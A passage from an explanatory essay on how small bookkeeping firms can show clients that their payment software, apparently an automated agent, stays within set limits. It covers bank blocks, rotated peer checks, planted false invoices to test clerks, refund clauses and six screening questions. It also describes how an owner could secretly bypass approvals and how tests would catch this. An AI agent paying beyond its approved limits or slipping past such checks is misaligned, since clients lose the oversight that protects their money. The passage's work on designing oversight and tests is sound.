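| Supplier changes | Notice to clients and the Monday test | $0 | The same | $0 |
| Total | | $670 | | $6,540 |

The lean version costs each of the 200 clients about 3 dollars a year, and the fuller one about 33. The lean version also takes staff time. At ten minutes per client, setting up the bank blocks takes 33 hours in the first year. Checking another firm's payments and running the Monday test take about 13 hours every year. At 30 dollars an hour, staff time adds nearly 1,400 dollars in the first year and about 400 in each later year. The figure of "a few hundred dollars" covers only the bills, not staff time.

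Two firms that check each other have a reason to be lenient. If six firms draw lots each year to decide who checks whom, and no two firms check each other, a lenient checker can't count on a favour in return. Clients have to agree to let another bookkeeper see their invoices, and they may prefer one from a different city, who is less likely to pass anything on to a local competitor. The clients, not the firm, should pick the 50 payments from their bank statements.

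The lean version depends on the false invoices. Suppose the owner secretly stops the approvals and gives the bank codes to the agent. The bank would see a valid code, the clients would still get their emails, and the other bookkeeper would find a record for every payment. But a client can test for the change by copying last month's bill from its wholesaler, replacing the account number with its own savings account number, and sending it in. A clerk who is paying attention will ring the client about the new number. If nobody is reading the invoices, the payment may well go through, but the money only moves between the client's own accounts. The contract should say that clients may do this, so nobody mistakes the test for fraud.

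Even an attentive clerk who catches 95 percent of these invoices will miss at least one of ten in about 40 percent of years, so a single miss should lead to more tests rather than an accusation. The weakness is that clients may not bother to send the invoices, which is the reason for the 25-dollar credit. If the agent alone stops half of the false invoices, a cheating owner faces a 50 percent chance of exposure even when only one client sends one. With this refund clause, a 10 percent chance is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

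A firm with some money to spare should probably pay for the accountant's planted invoices first, because they cost only 640 dollars and test the clerk every quarter whether or not clients take part. The independent check comes next. The deposit can wait, because the firm can pay most refunds without a cash reserve by taking half a month's fee off the next bill. The deposit mainly protects clients who have already left or whose bookkeeper has gone bankrupt.

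The two-person firm with ten clients could even skip the outside checker, set up the bank blocks in an afternoon, and invite every client to test it with a false invoice once a year. That wouldn't satisfy an insurer, but the clients would know more about their bookkeeper than most customers know about certified companies.

### Six questions for a client

A shop owner choosing a bookkeeper won't read an audit manual, but can ask these questions by telephone in perhaps fifteen minutes. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless. The strong answers come from the lean version of the limit, and the weak ones from an invented rival.

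| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | If only this answer is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can your software pay without a person? | "Invoices up to 500 dollars, to accounts you've paid before. Here is the full page." | "Our team oversees everything important." | Stop, because there is nothing to test |
| If it tried to pay more, what would stop it? | "Your bank, and only you can lift the block." | "The software is set up to ask us." | Don't connect the account until the bank block is in place |
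| May I send you a false invoice without warning? | "Yes, it's in the contract." | "That would disrupt our work." | Assume that nobody reads the invoices |
| Who checked you last, and who chose the payments? | "Another bookkeeper, drawn by lot. Clients chose them." | "We review ourselves every year." | Sign, but test more often |
| What went wrong in the past year? | "Two payments in May, after an update. We paid both clients 500 dollars." | "Nothing, ever." | Ask how they looked |
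| What happens if you break the limit, change it or sell the firm? | "A refund, 90 days' notice, and you can leave free if we sell." | "We'd never do that." | Sign for months, not years |

The first three answers determine whether to hire the firm, and the other three mostly affect how long to sign for and how closely to watch. Suppose the rival has a certificate from a well-known auditor and a generous refund clause, but its approval step is a setting in the supplier's product and it won't let the shop test that step with false invoices. The shop should prefer a plain two-person firm with no certificate, a bank block and an open invitation to test it, because the rival's certificate rests on a single visit last year and the supplier may update its product at any time.

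Unitree would have failed the second question. "We can't control how buyers use the dog" is an honest answer, but it means nothing enforces the promise. Clearpath would have done well on the first question but badly on the last, because its 2014 letter didn't cover a sale of the company.

A client who gets the weak answers can still ask the rival to let the bank hold large payments and to accept one false invoice a quarter. Both requests are almost no trouble for a rival that already reads the invoices, and a small firm could agree to them in the same call. If the rival agrees, the shop can reasonably hire it for three months and see how it handles the first false invoice. If the rival refuses, the shop has learned more than it could have from the certificate, because only a firm where nobody reads the invoices has much to lose by agreeing.
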